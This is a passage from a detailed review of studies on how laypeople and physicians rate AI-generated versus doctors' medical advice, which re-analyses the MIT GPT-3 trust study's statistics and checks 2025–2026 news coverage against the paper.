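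The first step is to undo the correction for multiple comparisons. With three comparisons, the sequential Bonferroni method triples the smallest p-value, doubles the middle one, and leaves the largest alone unless it is below the corrected middle value, in which case the method raises it to match. For trust, the corrected p-value is 0.1556 both for low-accuracy AI against doctors and for low-accuracy against high-accuracy AI. One of the two original values must therefore have been half of that, about 0.078, and the other between 0.078 and 0.156. The published figures don't show which is which, so it makes sense to try both ends of the range.

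The rest of the calculation, where ln is the natural logarithm, is:

z = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404 × ln p)

standard error = difference ÷ z

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error

| Original p-value | z | Standard error | 95% interval for the 0.21-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 1.76 | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.44 |
| 0.156 | 1.42 | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.50 |

These intervals are rough estimates, and Shekar and colleagues did not report them. They are based on the difference between the plain averages, while the p-values come from a statistical model whose estimate of the difference may have been slightly higher or lower.

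The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so participants are unlikely to have trusted the low-accuracy AI answers noticeably less than the doctors' answers. This is the most important finding for anyone worried about bad advice, and the study supports it fairly well for these particular answers. The upper end is close to half a point, more than the 0.41-point advantage of the high-accuracy AI answers. The data are therefore consistent with equal trust, but also with a clear preference for the low-accuracy AI answers over the doctors'.

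The team would have needed an equivalence test to claim that the two were equally trusted. As Halsey describes it, researchers choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. They can do this by checking whether a 90% confidence interval falls entirely within those limits. Here the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.45 at its widest. The team could have called the answers equivalent if it had set the limit at half a point beforehand, but with a limit of 0.3 points the result would have been inconclusive.

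### What participants said they would do

Participants' stated intentions were also similar for the low-accuracy AI answers and the other answers, and none of the differences was significant.

| What participants said they would do, 1 to 5 | Doctors | Low-accuracy AI | High-accuracy AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 0.094 |
| Search for more information | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 0.10 |
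| Seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.66 | 3.56 | 0.26 |

Average willingness to follow the advice was in the same order as average trust. The third experiment again differed slightly. Averaged across the labels, willingness to follow was 3.74 for the low-accuracy AI answers, 3.76 for the doctors' answers and 4.02 for the high-accuracy AI answers. These averages give little sign that people were more willing to follow low-accuracy AI advice than a doctor's, and some sign that they were less willing to follow it than high-accuracy AI advice.

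All nine averages in the table are above 3, the middle of the scale, so participants leaned on average towards following the advice, looking for more information and seeking medical attention. A person who does all three is in much less danger from a bad answer than one who only follows it. The averages don't show how many people would have followed a low-accuracy answer without checking it.

### Whether the advice was harmful

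The abstract goes further than these results. It says participants showed "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" and would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention", but the study measured neither harm nor unnecessary care.

The physicians rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and strength (how definite the advice was), but not what would happen to someone who followed it. The accuracy rating is a poor substitute for a rating of harm. The label "No" covered any inaccurate information, so it could apply to both a trivial mistake about how to tape a finger and a dangerous dose of a drug. The team kept completeness separate so that a physician could mark an answer as accurate but incomplete, which means a dangerous answer could also be rated accurate. For example, an answer to someone with chest pain might be rated highly accurate if it listed suitable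 remedies for heartburn but never mentioned a heart attack.

GPT-3's reply about subcutaneous emphysema doesn't mention a possible collapsed lung, so a reader might put off getting help. This omission is a greater danger than the reply's mistaken suggestion that lung surgery might help. That suggestion is unlikely to do much damage, because nobody can have the operation without seeing a surgeon, who would presumably notice the mistake.

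The claim about unnecessary medical attention has even less support. Participants were about as inclined to seek care after low-accuracy AI answers (3.66) as after high-accuracy ones (3.56), and the preprint does not describe the physicians judging which questions called for a visit to a doctor. Some clearly did, regardless of GPT-3's answer, such as those about constant headaches after a brain injury and unexplained air under the skin. Seeking medical attention after a doubtful answer is often the best thing to do, because a professional can correct it.

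The two questions can also overlap. GPT-3's answer about medical marijuana advised the person to consult a healthcare provider. Anyone who followed that advice would be seeking medical attention, which seems unlikely to cause harm.

The word "potentially" makes the abstract's first claim hard to refute, since almost any debatable medical advice could harm someone. Some of GPT-3's poor answers probably were dangerous. To find out whether people would follow them, the team could have asked the physicians how much harm each answer might cause and how likely that was, then compared what participants intended to do after reading safe and harmful answers.

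### Physicians who did not know the source

The team also tested the physicians themselves, and the results raise doubts about the accuracy labels. Three of the original four physicians also rated the 150 doctors' answers, knowing that doctors had written them. Six new physicians from the same two institutions then rated answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each one. Three received one set of 150 questions and answers, half from doctors and half from GPT-3. The other three received the same questions with the sources swapped. Every answer therefore had three ratings in each round, for a total score of 3 to 9.

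| Physicians' average score, 3 to 9 | AI answers | Doctors' answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source known | 7.00 | 8.12 | below 0.0001 |
| Accuracy, blinded | 8.11 | 8.24 | 0.23 |
| Completeness, source known | 6.29 | 7.29 | below 0.0001 |
| Completeness, blinded | 7.23 | 7.43 | 0.27 |

Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers more than a point less accurate than the doctors' answers. Among those who didn't know it, the difference was only 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.35, calculated from the published figures. This difference was also not significant, but that doesn't prove the answers were equally accurate. The doctors' answers may have been slightly more accurate, though probably by much less than a point.

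Shekar and colleagues concluded that physicians are biased against answers they know to be from an AI. That is plausible, but the two rounds differed in other ways too. Each round used different physicians, and very few of them. A gap of about one point would result if just one of the three original physicians rated every AI answer one step lower than the others did. The team's statistical test treated the 150 scores as independent, although they all came from the same three people, so the tiny p-value exaggerates how confident anyone can be about physicians in general. The original physicians could also compare both answers to every question, while each blinded physician saw only one.

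With the new physicians, scores rose by 1.11 points for the AI answers but only 0.12 for the doctors' answers. If these physicians were simply more generous, the doctors' scores should have risen more, so the difference favours the team's explanation. It isn't conclusive, because the doctors' answers were already close to the maximum of 9 and had less room to rise. Physicians who hurried and marked most answers Yes would also have pushed both averages towards the top and made them look alike.

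Alternatively, the original physicians may have read the AI answers more sceptically because they knew that language models make things up, and found real problems that the blinded physicians missed. Ratings from people who know the source can be unfair, but they aren't necessarily less accurate. Checking the disputed answers against medical guidelines would show which group was right.

The results also fit poorly with the abstract's statement that both experts and nonexperts were biased, "finding AI-generated responses to be more thorough and accurate than doctors' responses". The laypeople did find the high-accuracy AI answers more complete, and more often called them valid. But the physicians gave the AI answers lower average scores than the doctors' answers for both accuracy and completeness, whether or not they knew the source. The abstract describes the results better in a later sentence,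 which says that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

### What "despite low accuracy" means

Even physicians who knew that GPT-3's answers came from an AI placed 56% of them in the high-accuracy group. The study's title, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, could give the impression that GPT-3's medical advice was generally inaccurate, but "low accuracy" describes only the remaining answers. That label depends on the ratings of just four physicians.

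If those four were right, laypeople missed real weaknesses in the AI's advice and trusted it about as much as doctors' advice. "Overtrust" would then be a fair description, at least for the answers that contained errors. If the blinded physicians were closer to the truth, many of the low-accuracy answers may have been about as good as the doctors' answers, and laypeople who trusted the two about equally were being reasonable.

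The published averages imply that the blinded physicians gave the low-accuracy AI answers an average of at least about 7.0 points out of 9. The 150 AI answers averaged 8.11, for a total of about 1,216 points. If all 84 high-accuracy answers received the full 9 points, they would account for 756, leaving 460 for the 66 low-accuracy answers, or 7.0 each. A score of 7 is equivalent to one Yes and two Maybes, and it was also the team's threshold for high accuracy when three physicians rated an answer instead of four. The 30 answers in the experiments could have averaged less than 7.0 if the team happened to choose the worst of the 66.

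Some of the doctors' answers also scored low for accuracy. The scores from physicians who knew the source averaged close to the maximum but had a standard deviation of 1.58, which is only possible if at least nine of the 150 doctors' answers scored 6 or less, a level the team counted as low accuracy. The team does not seem to have removed such answers, so participants may have been comparing doubtful AI answers with a set of doctors' answers that included some doubtful ones.

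The blinded scores seem fairer for comparing GPT-3 with doctors, since the physicians applied the same standard to both. They are not clearly better for finding errors, because some suspicion may help physicians notice them. The team already has blinded scores for each of the 30 low-accuracy answers that participants read, and could report their average. If those scores were also low, the case that participants trusted these answers too much would be considerably stronger.

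Another approach is to use problems with a definite right answer, which avoids disputes over what counts as accurate. Researchers did this in a diagnosis study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and found that wrong AI advice with an explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%.

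## What changes when people are told the source

In the MIT team's third experiment, participants trusted the same answers more when they believed a doctor had written them than when they believed an AI had. This cancelled the lead that GPT-3's high-accuracy answers had among people who didn't know the source. Other teams have found a similar effect with far larger samples. Two of them also varied the text, which helps explain why some studies conclude that people prefer AI and others that they prefer doctors.

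### The same answers under three labels

Shekar and colleagues gave 100 new participants the same task as in the second experiment, but this time the survey opened with a source label. One group read that all the responses came from a doctor, another that they came from an AI, and a third that they came from a doctor assisted by AI. The team assigned the labels at random, regardless of the responses' actual source, so someone in the doctor group would typically have read about three answers from doctors and seven from GPT-3.

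| Average trust, 1 to 5 | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "doctor assisted by AI" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI answers | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0.004 |
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 0.022 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 | 0.49 |

The p-values come from tests of whether the label made any difference within each row. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more under the "doctor" label than under either of the other labels. For the doctors' own answers, the only significant difference in trust was between the "doctor" and "doctor assisted by AI" labels. The labels had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers.

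The labels also had no significant effect on responses to any of the other seven questions. Participants were slightly more willing to follow a high-accuracy AI answer when they thought it came from a doctor (4.14, against 3.93 under the AI label) and felt less need to look for more information (3.30 against 3.75), but chance could explain both differences.

The team ran 24 tests, eight for each kind of answer, and two were significant. Chance alone would produce about one. This experiment by itself would be weak evidence of an effect on trust, but the effect is probably real because both significant results point the same way and larger studies had similar results.

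Shekar and colleagues described a "synergistic effect", in which a desirable source and an accurate answer together produce the highest trust. The averages fit this description, since trust was 0.45 points higher with the doctor label than with the AI label for high-accuracy AI answers, but only 0.16 points higher for low-accuracy ones. The first effect was statistically significant and the second was not, but that does not show that the two effects differ. Showing this requires a direct test of the difference between 0.45 and 0.16, which the preprint does not report.

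The experiment also had no group without a label, so it can't show whether the doctor label raised trust or the AI label lowered it.

### Accurate AI answers with a truthful label

The team did not report the comparison closest to ordinary life, in which people know which answers come from an AI and which come from doctors. Readers can calculate it from the published averages.

| Average trust, 1 to 5 | High-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers | Difference |
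|---|---|---|---|
| No label (second experiment) | 4.26 | 3.85 | +0.41 |
| Both labelled "doctor" | 4.55 | 4.15 | +0.40 |
| Both labelled "AI" | 4.10 | 3.87 | +0.23 |
| Both labelled "doctor assisted by AI" | 4.10 | 3.75 | +0.35 |
| Each labelled truthfully | 4.10 | 4.15 | −0.05 |

Participants trusted the AI's answers more than the doctors' whenever both had the same label, but not when the labels were truthful. The low-accuracy AI answers scored 0.21 points above the doctors' answers in the blinded experiment, but with truthful labels they scored 3.93, which was 0.22 points below the doctors' answers.

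These comparisons are rough. The study's roughly 1,000 ratings cover nine combinations of answer and label, so each combination has about 110 ratings from about 33 people. The comparison of truthfully labelled answers is also between different groups of people, and one group may have rated more generously. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.17 points for a comparison between two label groups. The 95% confidence interval for the truthful difference is therefore about −0.4 to 0.3, so either source could have a modest lead. The lower ratings of the low-accuracy answers could also be due to chance.

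Even so, neither this experiment nor the blinded one supports the idea that people trust an AI's medical advice over a doctor's when they know which is which.

### Experiments with identical text

The best-known label experiments appeared in *Nature Medicine* in July 2024, a few weeks before the MIT preprint. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same text, but the named author was either a human physician, an AI, or a human physician working with AI. ChatGPT had drafted all the replies and a physician had edited and checked them, so the third label was the most accurate.

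The first study had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, with 350 for each label. They rated the advice more reliable when they thought it came from a physician alone. The gap was small, at 0.28 standard deviations against the AI label and 0.29 against the combined label. The results for empathy were similar, but the label did not affect how easy people found the text to understand.

The second study repeated these results with 1,230 people chosen to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. These participants were also at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI was involved.

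Reis and colleagues then offered participants a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% saved it in both the physician group and the AI group, and 23% did in the combined group, but the differences were not significant. Saving the link was the only behavior measured in these participants, and it is very different from following medical advice.

These studies give a better estimate of the label effect than the MIT experiment because they had ten times as many people and the researchers registered their plans in advance. In the second study, the researchers excluded 137 people who could not correctly name the source at the end. That makes the test of the label cleaner, but it probably overstates how much labels matter in practice, since some readers don't notice them.

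### Doctors who use AI

Participants in both the MIT and the *Nature Medicine* experiments gave poor ratings to advice labeled as coming from a doctor and AI together, which is a problem for hospitals that want doctors to supervise AI. Shekar and colleagues recommended combining doctors and AI, but acknowledged that their own participants' ratings seemed to contradict this.

Two later experiments asked about the professional instead of a piece of advice. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) randomly assigned 1,762 people to four groups and measured trust and intention to seek help on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63 when the description ruled out AI, 0.50 in the control group, 0.34 with moderate use of AI, and 0.30 with extensive use. The gap between the highest and lowest averages would be about 1.3 points on a five-point scale, several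 times the gaps in the experiments where people read an answer.

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison with 1,276 adults, found much smaller differences. Participants rated a physician's trustworthiness at 3.88 on average when the description did not mention AI, 3.62 when the physician used it for diagnosis and 3.66 when the physician used it only for administration. Software for paperwork gives patients little reason to doubt a doctor's medical judgement, so participants seem to have been reacting to the mention of AI more than to any particular risk.

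In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at a single clinic, patients had significantly more confidence in doctors supported by a language model than in a language model alone. Their confidence in doctors working without one was only slightly higher than in the model alone, and that difference was not significant.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

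Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether people would trust a specialised medical AI more than a general chatbot. In July 2025, they randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to read advice attributed to a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and varied only the named source.

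Two of the scenarios concerned health risks, one about whether someone with high cholesterol should eat eggs and the other about whether someone with chest discomfort should go to the emergency room. In each, half the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room at once. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux in the chest scenario because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

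On a scale from 1 to 5, the advice scored 3.53 for credibility when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. The two AI sources did not differ significantly, so describing an AI as medically trained did not measurably raise its score. Participants rated the human nurse highest, but all three averages were above 3, which stood for moderate credibility.

Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for the question about eggs and 0.48 for the one about chest discomfort. Landrum and colleagues concluded that the message matters more than the source. Their figures support this for ratings of whether the patient should take the advice. On a four-point scale, those ratings differed by 0.28 points between intuitive and surprising advice, and by about 0.15 between a nurse and an AI. For credibility, intuitiveness and source had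 effects of about the same size.

People trusted the surprising advice less even though it was correct. This matters for the MIT findings because it shows that laypeople can also misjudge accuracy by distrusting good advice. Someone who judges advice by whether it sounds right will accept a well-worded mistake and may reject correct advice that surprises them. The experiment did not include wrong advice, though, and Landrum said in Dolan (2026), *People trust human nurses more than AI*, an article for PsyPost, that the team had not studied whether people can tell when AI medical advice is right or wrong.

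Participants who were more sceptical of doctors and more confident in managing their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18). Ratings of ChatGPT showed no such correlation. Landrum called this part of the work exploratory, and her team is running another study to check whether the result holds.

### When an AI disagrees with the doctor

People may rate advice lower when it comes from an AI and still doubt their doctor when an AI disagrees. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 135 American adults talk online about the stresses in their lives with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a doctor. Dr. Alex held a short session of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour, and recommended it for the future. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot,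 which either agreed or disagreed.

Disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain to participants, and this uncertainty was associated with lower trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible, but it also made the doctor seem lazier, perhaps because the consultation looked unnecessary.

Accounts conflict on whether doctors seemed lazier when an AI agreed with them or when it disagreed. The paper's abstract links perceived laziness to agreement. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links it to disagreement, as does the headline of a summary for clinicians, Shannon (2026), *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*. The abstract is the safer guide because it is the researchers' own account, though one of them, S. Shyam Sundar, also discussed in the press release how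 doctors could avoid seeming lazy when an AI disagrees.

According to Penn State, the effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, and disagreement raised uncertainty most among those who believed machines are more accurate and objective than people. With 135 participants, the results for these subgroups are tentative. A chatbot recommending therapy for everyday stress is also a poor stand-in for a doctor the patient has known for years. The study is better evidence that an AI's disagreement can make people uncertain than of how much it would do so in a real clinic.

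### Why both preferences can be true

Blinded ratings measure what people think of the text, while a label experiment with identical text measures the reputation of the source. The two results don't contradict each other, because the same person can prefer the text written by one source and still prefer advice labeled as coming from the other.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments that vary the text and the label separately. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in late 2023. Nearly all the committee's members were current or former patients. The respondents' median age was 57, making them a much older group than the MIT participants. They read replies to three imagined messages, about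 a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or ChatGPT had written each reply, which came with a statement naming a human author, a statement naming an AI, or no statement.

Respondents were more satisfied with ChatGPT's text than with human text, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37). They were less satisfied when a statement named an AI rather than a human as the author, by 0.13 points (0.05 to 0.22). Naming a human made no significant difference compared with no statement, which suggests that patients assume a person has written to them unless told otherwise. The preference for AI text is based on only three pairs of human and AI replies, one pair for each message, and the AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed.

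In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer 75 questions at about the same length as health professionals had. The 142 survey participants, most of them under 25, trusted GPT-4's answers more than the professionals', and trusted both more when they were labelled as a human professional's. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both results. Two researchers had checked GPT-4's answers and kept only those without harmful content, so the paper does not test trust in harmful advice.

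If the effects of text and label simply add together, the result for truthful labels follows:

truthful difference = difference due to the text + difference due to the label

| AI minus human, in points on a five-point scale | Due to the text | Due to the label | With truthful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues, satisfaction | +0.30 | −0.13 | +0.17 |
| Shekar and colleagues, trust in high-accuracy AI answers | +0.32 | −0.37 | −0.05 |

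The MIT figures are averages over the "doctor" and "AI" labels. The effect of the text was almost the same in the two studies, but the AI label lowered ratings more in the MIT experiment. This may be because the source affects trust more than satisfaction, or because the MIT estimate is imprecise. Better or longer AI answers would increase the effect of the text, and the effect of the label could change as experience with AI changes people's opinion of it.

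Labels may do little to protect people from bad advice. When AI answers were labeled as a doctor's, participants in the MIT study trusted the high-accuracy ones 0.46 points more than the low-accuracy ones. When the answers were labeled as AI, the gap was only 0.17 points, because that label reduced trust mainly in the high-accuracy answers. The team did not test this difference, and it could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that knowing an answer came from an AI helped people judge its quality.

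## What the news reported in January 2026, checked against the paper

The claim that people trust AI medical advice over doctors' advice "even when it's wrong" had already appeared in a headline by August 2025. It conflates two findings. Participants who didn't know the source preferred GPT-3's high-accuracy answers to the doctors' answers, and they rated its low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors'. Shekar and colleagues did not show that people prefer an AI's wrong answers to a doctor's. Reporters introduced several of the mistakes in the coverage, but one of the worst, about what medical experts thought of the AI, came from the paper's abstract.

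### The coverage in 2025

The technology site ZDNET ran *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* (2025) on 18 August, three months after the journal article appeared. The headline continued "even when it's wrong, study finds". The writer was more careful in most of the story. He or she described all three experiments, identified the AI as OpenAI's "older GPT-3 model", explained that the source labels in the third experiment were random, and reported the physicians' results correctly.

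The writer had evidently read the journal article, since one long quotation in the story differs by a few words from the preprint and presumably comes from the later version. But ZDNET placed the study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* instead of *NEJM AI*. The story opens with an opinion piece by Isaac Kohane, the editor of *NEJM AI*, which ZDNET also placed in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and this may be how the two journals got mixed up. ZDNET gave the publication date as June instead of May. June could be the date of the monthly issue.

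The story goes wrong mainly where the writer sums up. The writer first describes the low-accuracy answers as ones that doctors thought "wrong, or at least possibly inaccurate", but by the end drops the qualification and says people trust the AI "even when the advice is wrong". ZDNET also quoted the finding that AI answers were "significantly more trustworthy" without adding that it applied only to the high-accuracy ones. In the summary, the writer claims that even doctors can't tell AI from a human. This seems to come from the blinded physicians, who gave the two sources similar scores for accuracy, but someone can find two answers equally accurate and still recognise which one a machine wrote.

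JikGuard, a company that sells protection against cheating in computer games, reposted the whole article on its website. The Indian news site NewsBytes also covered the study in August.

Hedrih's PsyPost article of 10 October is the most accurate retelling. He named the right journal and the right model, explained how four physicians had sorted the AI's answers, and reported in his first paragraph that low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers received similar ratings. He was also the only one of these writers to ask whether volunteers on a forum fairly represented doctors. He made one mistake, reporting that participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above both other kinds. The difference between the two kinds of AI answer was not significant.

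The website Digital Health Insights followed on 3 November with *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025). The writer gave the correct journal and month and explained that the doctors' answers were posts on an online platform. The full headline closely resembles ZDNET's. Both include "even when it's wrong" and use "patients" for people who were only imagining themselves as patients. The writer may have seen ZDNET's story or a copy of it, but the body of the article follows and quotes the journal's abstract.

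Digital Health Insights went further than ZDNET by saying in its opening paragraph that the preference for AI "held up even when the AI's guidance was incorrect". A few paragraphs later, it quoted the team's statement that low-accuracy answers "performed very similarly to doctors' responses", which does not show a preference for AI. It also described the AI as making "clear factual mistakes", although physicians had considered most of the low-accuracy answers debatable. The article never named GPT-3, so readers could not tell from it how old the model was.

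The article also attributes the results to the smooth, jargon-free way that AI programs write. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it. The article cites a 2023 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, in which 52% of respondents preferred human doctors for diagnosis and treatment, as an example of a similar pattern. That result fits badly with the headline, which doesn't distinguish between choosing who should treat you and rating an unsigned paragraph.

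O'Donnell quoted Pat Pataranutaporn, a member of the MIT team, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. Pataranutaporn thought that dropping medical disclaimers would make people "less worried that this tool will hallucinate" and so increase use. O'Donnell mentioned that Pataranutaporn had himself researched how people use AI for medical advice, but presented him as an outside expert on someone else's study.

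### How the story came back in January

NewsBytes reported on the study again on 25 January 2026. Two days later, a blogger discussed it in *The AI Will See You Now* (2026), citing a recent *New York Post* article that had "touched upon" it, which suggests that the study was only part of the article.

The *Post* is the likely source of the January coverage, for two reasons. First, both NewsBytes and the blogger reported that people had rated the AI's answers more "accurate, valid, trustworthy, and complete". Participants in the second experiment didn't rate accuracy as such. In the abstract, the team summarised their ratings as "valid, trustworthy, and complete/satisfactory", and used "accurate" only in a separate sentence about experts and nonexperts. Two writers are unlikely to have combined these sentences in the same way by chance. The blogger could have taken the list from NewsBytes,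 but credited the *Post*, so it is simpler to suppose that both took it from there.

The other reason is that NewsBytes quoted Darren Lebl, a spine specialist at the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York, on patients who challenge their doctors with something ChatGPT has told them. *Bad AI Advice Sending People to the ER*, an entry on When AI Goes Wrong, a website that collects AI failures, shows that Lebl made these remarks to the *Post*. So NewsBytes drew on the newspaper's reporting at least once. This is weaker evidence about the MIT study, because the *Post* could have used Lebl's remarks in more than one article. The entry is about people who went to hospital after following a chatbot's advice, including a man who tried to remove a growth himself, a case that VICE also described.

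The traceable January coverage consists of one news story, one blog post, and a newspaper article known only from what other people took from it. All three are in English and come from the United States and India. There may well have been more, since news sites often rewrite each other's stories without giving credit.

The blogger reported that people preferred the AI's answers "across the board", but didn't mention that the study included both high- and low-accuracy answers, that the AI was GPT-3, or that participants didn't know who had written what. The blogger then worried about cheap clinics where an AI decides who gets to see the one human on duty, while people who can pay see doctors. That worry may be reasonable, but an experiment in which people rated short written replies has little bearing on it.

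### The main claims

The table covers the main claims that circulated between August 2025 and January 2026.

| Claim in the coverage | What is accurate | Where the problem began |
|---|---|---|
| The study is "recent" | *NEJM AI* published it in May 2025, eight months before the January stories, and the AI dates from 2022 | Press |
| It appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | It appeared in *NEJM AI*, a separate journal from the same publisher | Press |
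| It tested "AI like ChatGPT" | It tested GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT | Press, helped by an abstract that doesn't name the model |
| 300 "experts and non-experts" took part | About 300 laypeople took part, and ten physicians rated answers separately | Press, probably from misreading the abstract |
| Experts rated the AI's answers more accurate than doctors' | Physicians gave the AI's answers lower average scores | Abstract |
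| People trust AI over doctors | They did so for high-accuracy answers when they didn't know the source | Press, which dropped the conditions |
| They do so even when the AI is wrong | They rated low-accuracy answers about level with doctors' answers, and most of those were debatable, not plainly wrong | Both |

The least important mistake is naming the journal as the *New England Journal of Medicine* instead of *NEJM AI*. *NEJM AI* is peer-reviewed, and appearing there makes the study no better or worse. But the *New England Journal of Medicine* is far better known, and its name gives a small online experiment more authority than it would otherwise have.

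The errors about the date and the model matter more, especially together. The manuscript reached *NEJM AI* in June 2023, so most of the work was probably at least two and a half years old by January 2026. By then, OpenAI had switched the model off for two years. Someone who read about a recent study of AI like ChatGPT would naturally assume that researchers had tested something close to the chatbot on their own phone. The team could have prevented some of this by naming the model in the abstract. The abstract, which the MIT Media Lab reproduces on its project page, refers only to "a large language model", so a reporter who read nothing else couldn't have known which one it was. ZDNET and Hedrih both named GPT-3, so they had clearly read further.

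The description of the 300 participants as "experts and non-experts" probably also comes from the abstract, where the team gave the number of participants as 300 and wrote a few sentences later that "both experts and nonexperts exhibited bias". A hurried reader could conclude that the 300 included both. Counting the physicians among the participants gives the impression that doctors fell for the bad advice too, when doctors had marked that advice as doubtful.

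### What the team got wrong first

The claim about experts is the clearest case of reporters repeating an error from the paper itself. The abstract says that experts as well as laypeople found the AI's answers "more thorough and accurate than doctors' responses", but the physicians' own scores favored the doctors' responses. The MIT Media Lab's page repeats the sentence, Hedrih and Digital Health Insights each paraphrased it, and it was still circulating in January. Relying on the abstract of a peer-reviewed paper is understandable, but ZDNET avoided the error by describing the physicians' actual ratings.

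Hedrih and Digital Health Insights also repeated the abstract's statements about harmful advice and unnecessary medical attention, neither of which the study measured. Digital Health Insights added other consequences, such as delayed diagnoses and misuse of medication. Following bad advice could lead to these, but the participants only rated what they might do. Readers of the article could easily think the researchers had observed behaviour that would lead to such consequences.

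The full title of the 2024 preprint included the claim that people consider the AI's answers "as valid as doctors". It described AI and doctors as equal in people's eyes, which is closer to the results than the later headlines were. For the journal, the team shortened the title to claim only that people "overtrust" AI advice, with no mention of doctors. A person can overtrust a chatbot and still trust their doctor a good deal more, though "overtrust" sounds much like trusting AI over doctors.

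The words "over doctors" did not come from either title, but they had some support elsewhere in the team's writing. A heading in the preprint described low-accuracy AI answers as "deemed more trustworthy". The journal article, in the passage that ZDNET quoted, called participants' opinion of those answers "comparable with, if not superior to" their opinion of doctors' answers. The abstract used a similar phrase, "comparable with, if not stronger than", about what people said they would do. The averages leaned that way, though not significantly. A reporter who read "if not superior" several times in one paper could understandably think that the team had found a preference.

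The word "wrong" has a similar history. Shekar and colleagues called the answers "low accuracy", then described them in the abstract as "inaccurate or inappropriate". Headline writers went further and used "wrong" because it is short and everyone understands it. A fuller description, such as "rated debatable by some of four physicians", would be too long for a headline.

The headline would be more defensible without the comparison. Participants generally trusted the low-accuracy answers and rated them only slightly lower, if at all, than the accurate ones. "People trust AI medical advice even when doctors have doubts about it" would be a fair summary, at least when people don't know where the advice came from. With the comparison, an accurate headline would have to be something like "People rate an old AI's doubtful medical answers about as highly as doctors' forum posts", which is still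 a worrying finding.

None of these headlines reflects the third experiment, in which people trusted the AI's accurate answers more when they were labeled "doctor" than when they were labeled "AI". ZDNET did report this result and put a version of it, that people "can be led to believe AI is a doctor", under its own subheading. This finding is the most relevant to someone who knows they are using a chatbot, and it runs counter to the headline.

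### Other news about AI and health that month

AI and health were already in the news when the January stories appeared. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health that month, a separate part of ChatGPT for health questions. Landrum and colleagues mention the announcement in the background to their experiment on nurses and chatbots.

A news list from George Mason University (2026) has an item dated 6 January in which experts "sound alarm" at a report that more than 40 million Americans turn to ChatGPT for medical advice. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), from March, attributes the figure to OpenAI and gives it as more than 40 million people a day. Here too details changed as the story spread, and the January item limits the figure to Americans and omits that it is daily.

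The *Post* might have taken up the eight-month-old study because an editor had just read about ChatGPT Health or the 40 million users, but that is only a guess. The blog post of 27 January mentions neither, and the other traceable coverage gives no sign that either one was the reason.

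## Experiments in which laypeople use AI advice to make a decision

The participants in the MIT study rated answers, and nothing depended on their ratings. Other researchers have given laypeople a medical problem, let an AI help, and checked their answers. Two large experiments of this kind, published in 2026, produced results that seem to conflict, largely because the tasks differed. People in one experiment gained little from chatbots that could solve the problem on their own, while people in the other made mistakes by following an AI's advice. In both experiments, laypeople had trouble telling good advice from bad.

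### Measuring reliance

A high rating doesn't show that an answer changed someone's mind, because the person may have believed the same thing already. To measure reliance, researchers can ask people for their own answer, show them the advice, and then ask again. If there is a known right answer, this gives two figures:

share of correct advice taken = people who switch to the right answer ÷ people who started wrong and received correct advice

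share of wrong advice resisted = people who keep the right answer ÷ people who started right and received wrong advice

Good judgement means scoring high on both measures. Someone who follows all the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores all of it scores the reverse.

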